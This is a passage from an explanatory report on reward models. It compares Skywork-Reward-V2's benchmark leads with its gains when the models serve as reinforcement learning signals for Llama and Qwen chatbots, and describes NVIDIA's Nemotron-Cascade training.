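On the private set, each lead is six to nine points smaller than on the seven-benchmark average, and the smallest model falls behind GPT-4o. The type of test probably explains more of this drop than any inflation of the benchmark scores. Like the private set, PPE Preference uses human judgements, and the leads there are much closer to those on the private set.

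The largest model's lead holds on a private set of pairs that outsiders could not have leaked into its training data. However, the team built this set itself and does not report its size. If the set's annotators followed the same guidelines as the training data's annotators, Skywork's models would have an advantage. The test also compares the scalar models with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are general chatbots, not trained reasoning judges.

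### Training chatbots with the scores

Liu and colleagues tested their reward models as training signals. They trained two base models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on example answers, then applied reinforcement learning with one of four scalar reward models. The table shows the resulting chatbots' average scores on four tests (two versions of Arena Hard, MT-Bench and WildBench), all graded by language models.

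| Reward model | Its average on seven reward model benchmarks | Chatbot from Llama-3.1-8B | Chatbot from Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (example answers only) | – | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Skywork 2024, Llama, 8B | 69.1% | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Skywork 2024, Gemma 2, 27B | 71.2% | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-4B | 77.8% | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 85.8% | 40.9 | 52.3 |
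| Developer's own chat version | – | 40.2 | 51.2 |

For both base models, the four reward models rank in the same order on the benchmarks as they do by the quality of the chatbots they help train. Reinforcement learning with the older 8-billion-parameter reward model made the Llama chatbot worse than training on example answers alone, while using the new model of the same size raised the score by 7.7 points. Better preference data seems to have produced better chatbots as well as higher benchmark scores.

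Some of the advantage may come from the experimental set-up. The team selected the training prompts from its own preference pool, so the new reward models had probably trained on some of them. The graders are language models and may favour the same kinds of answers as the language models that helped label Skywork's data. The new Llama reward model also leads the 27-billion-parameter one by 6.5 points for the Llama chatbot, compared with 3.3 for the Qwen one. Fein and colleagues cite earlier evidence that reinforcement learning works better when the reward model and chatbot share a base model. A shared base model cannot explain the whole lead, because the new Llama model was also the best reward model for Qwen.

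This experiment supports the case for curated data, but it doesn't show whether training with a scalar reward model produces a better chatbot than training with a reasoning judge, because it didn't use a reasoning judge as the reward.

NVIDIA, whose researchers also built BR-RM and the HelpSteer3 judges, used scores from a reward model to train its Nemotron-Cascade chatbots. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), Wang, Lee and colleagues describe using the reward model to score general helpfulness and creative writing, fixed rules to check mathematics, and code execution to check programming.

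The team trained on one kind of task at a time, partly because some checks take much longer than others. Rules can check mathematics almost instantly, so the chatbot can learn from those rewards without waiting for slower tests of code. A judge that writes a long analysis for every comparison would cause similar delays, so developers have a practical reason to prefer a scalar model even if the judge is somewhat more accurate.

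Wang and colleagues found that training with the reward model's scores also helped on reasoning tasks, partly by making answers less wordy. The 8-billion-parameter chatbot's score on Arena Hard rose from 70.0 to 87.9 over all the stages of reinforcement learning.
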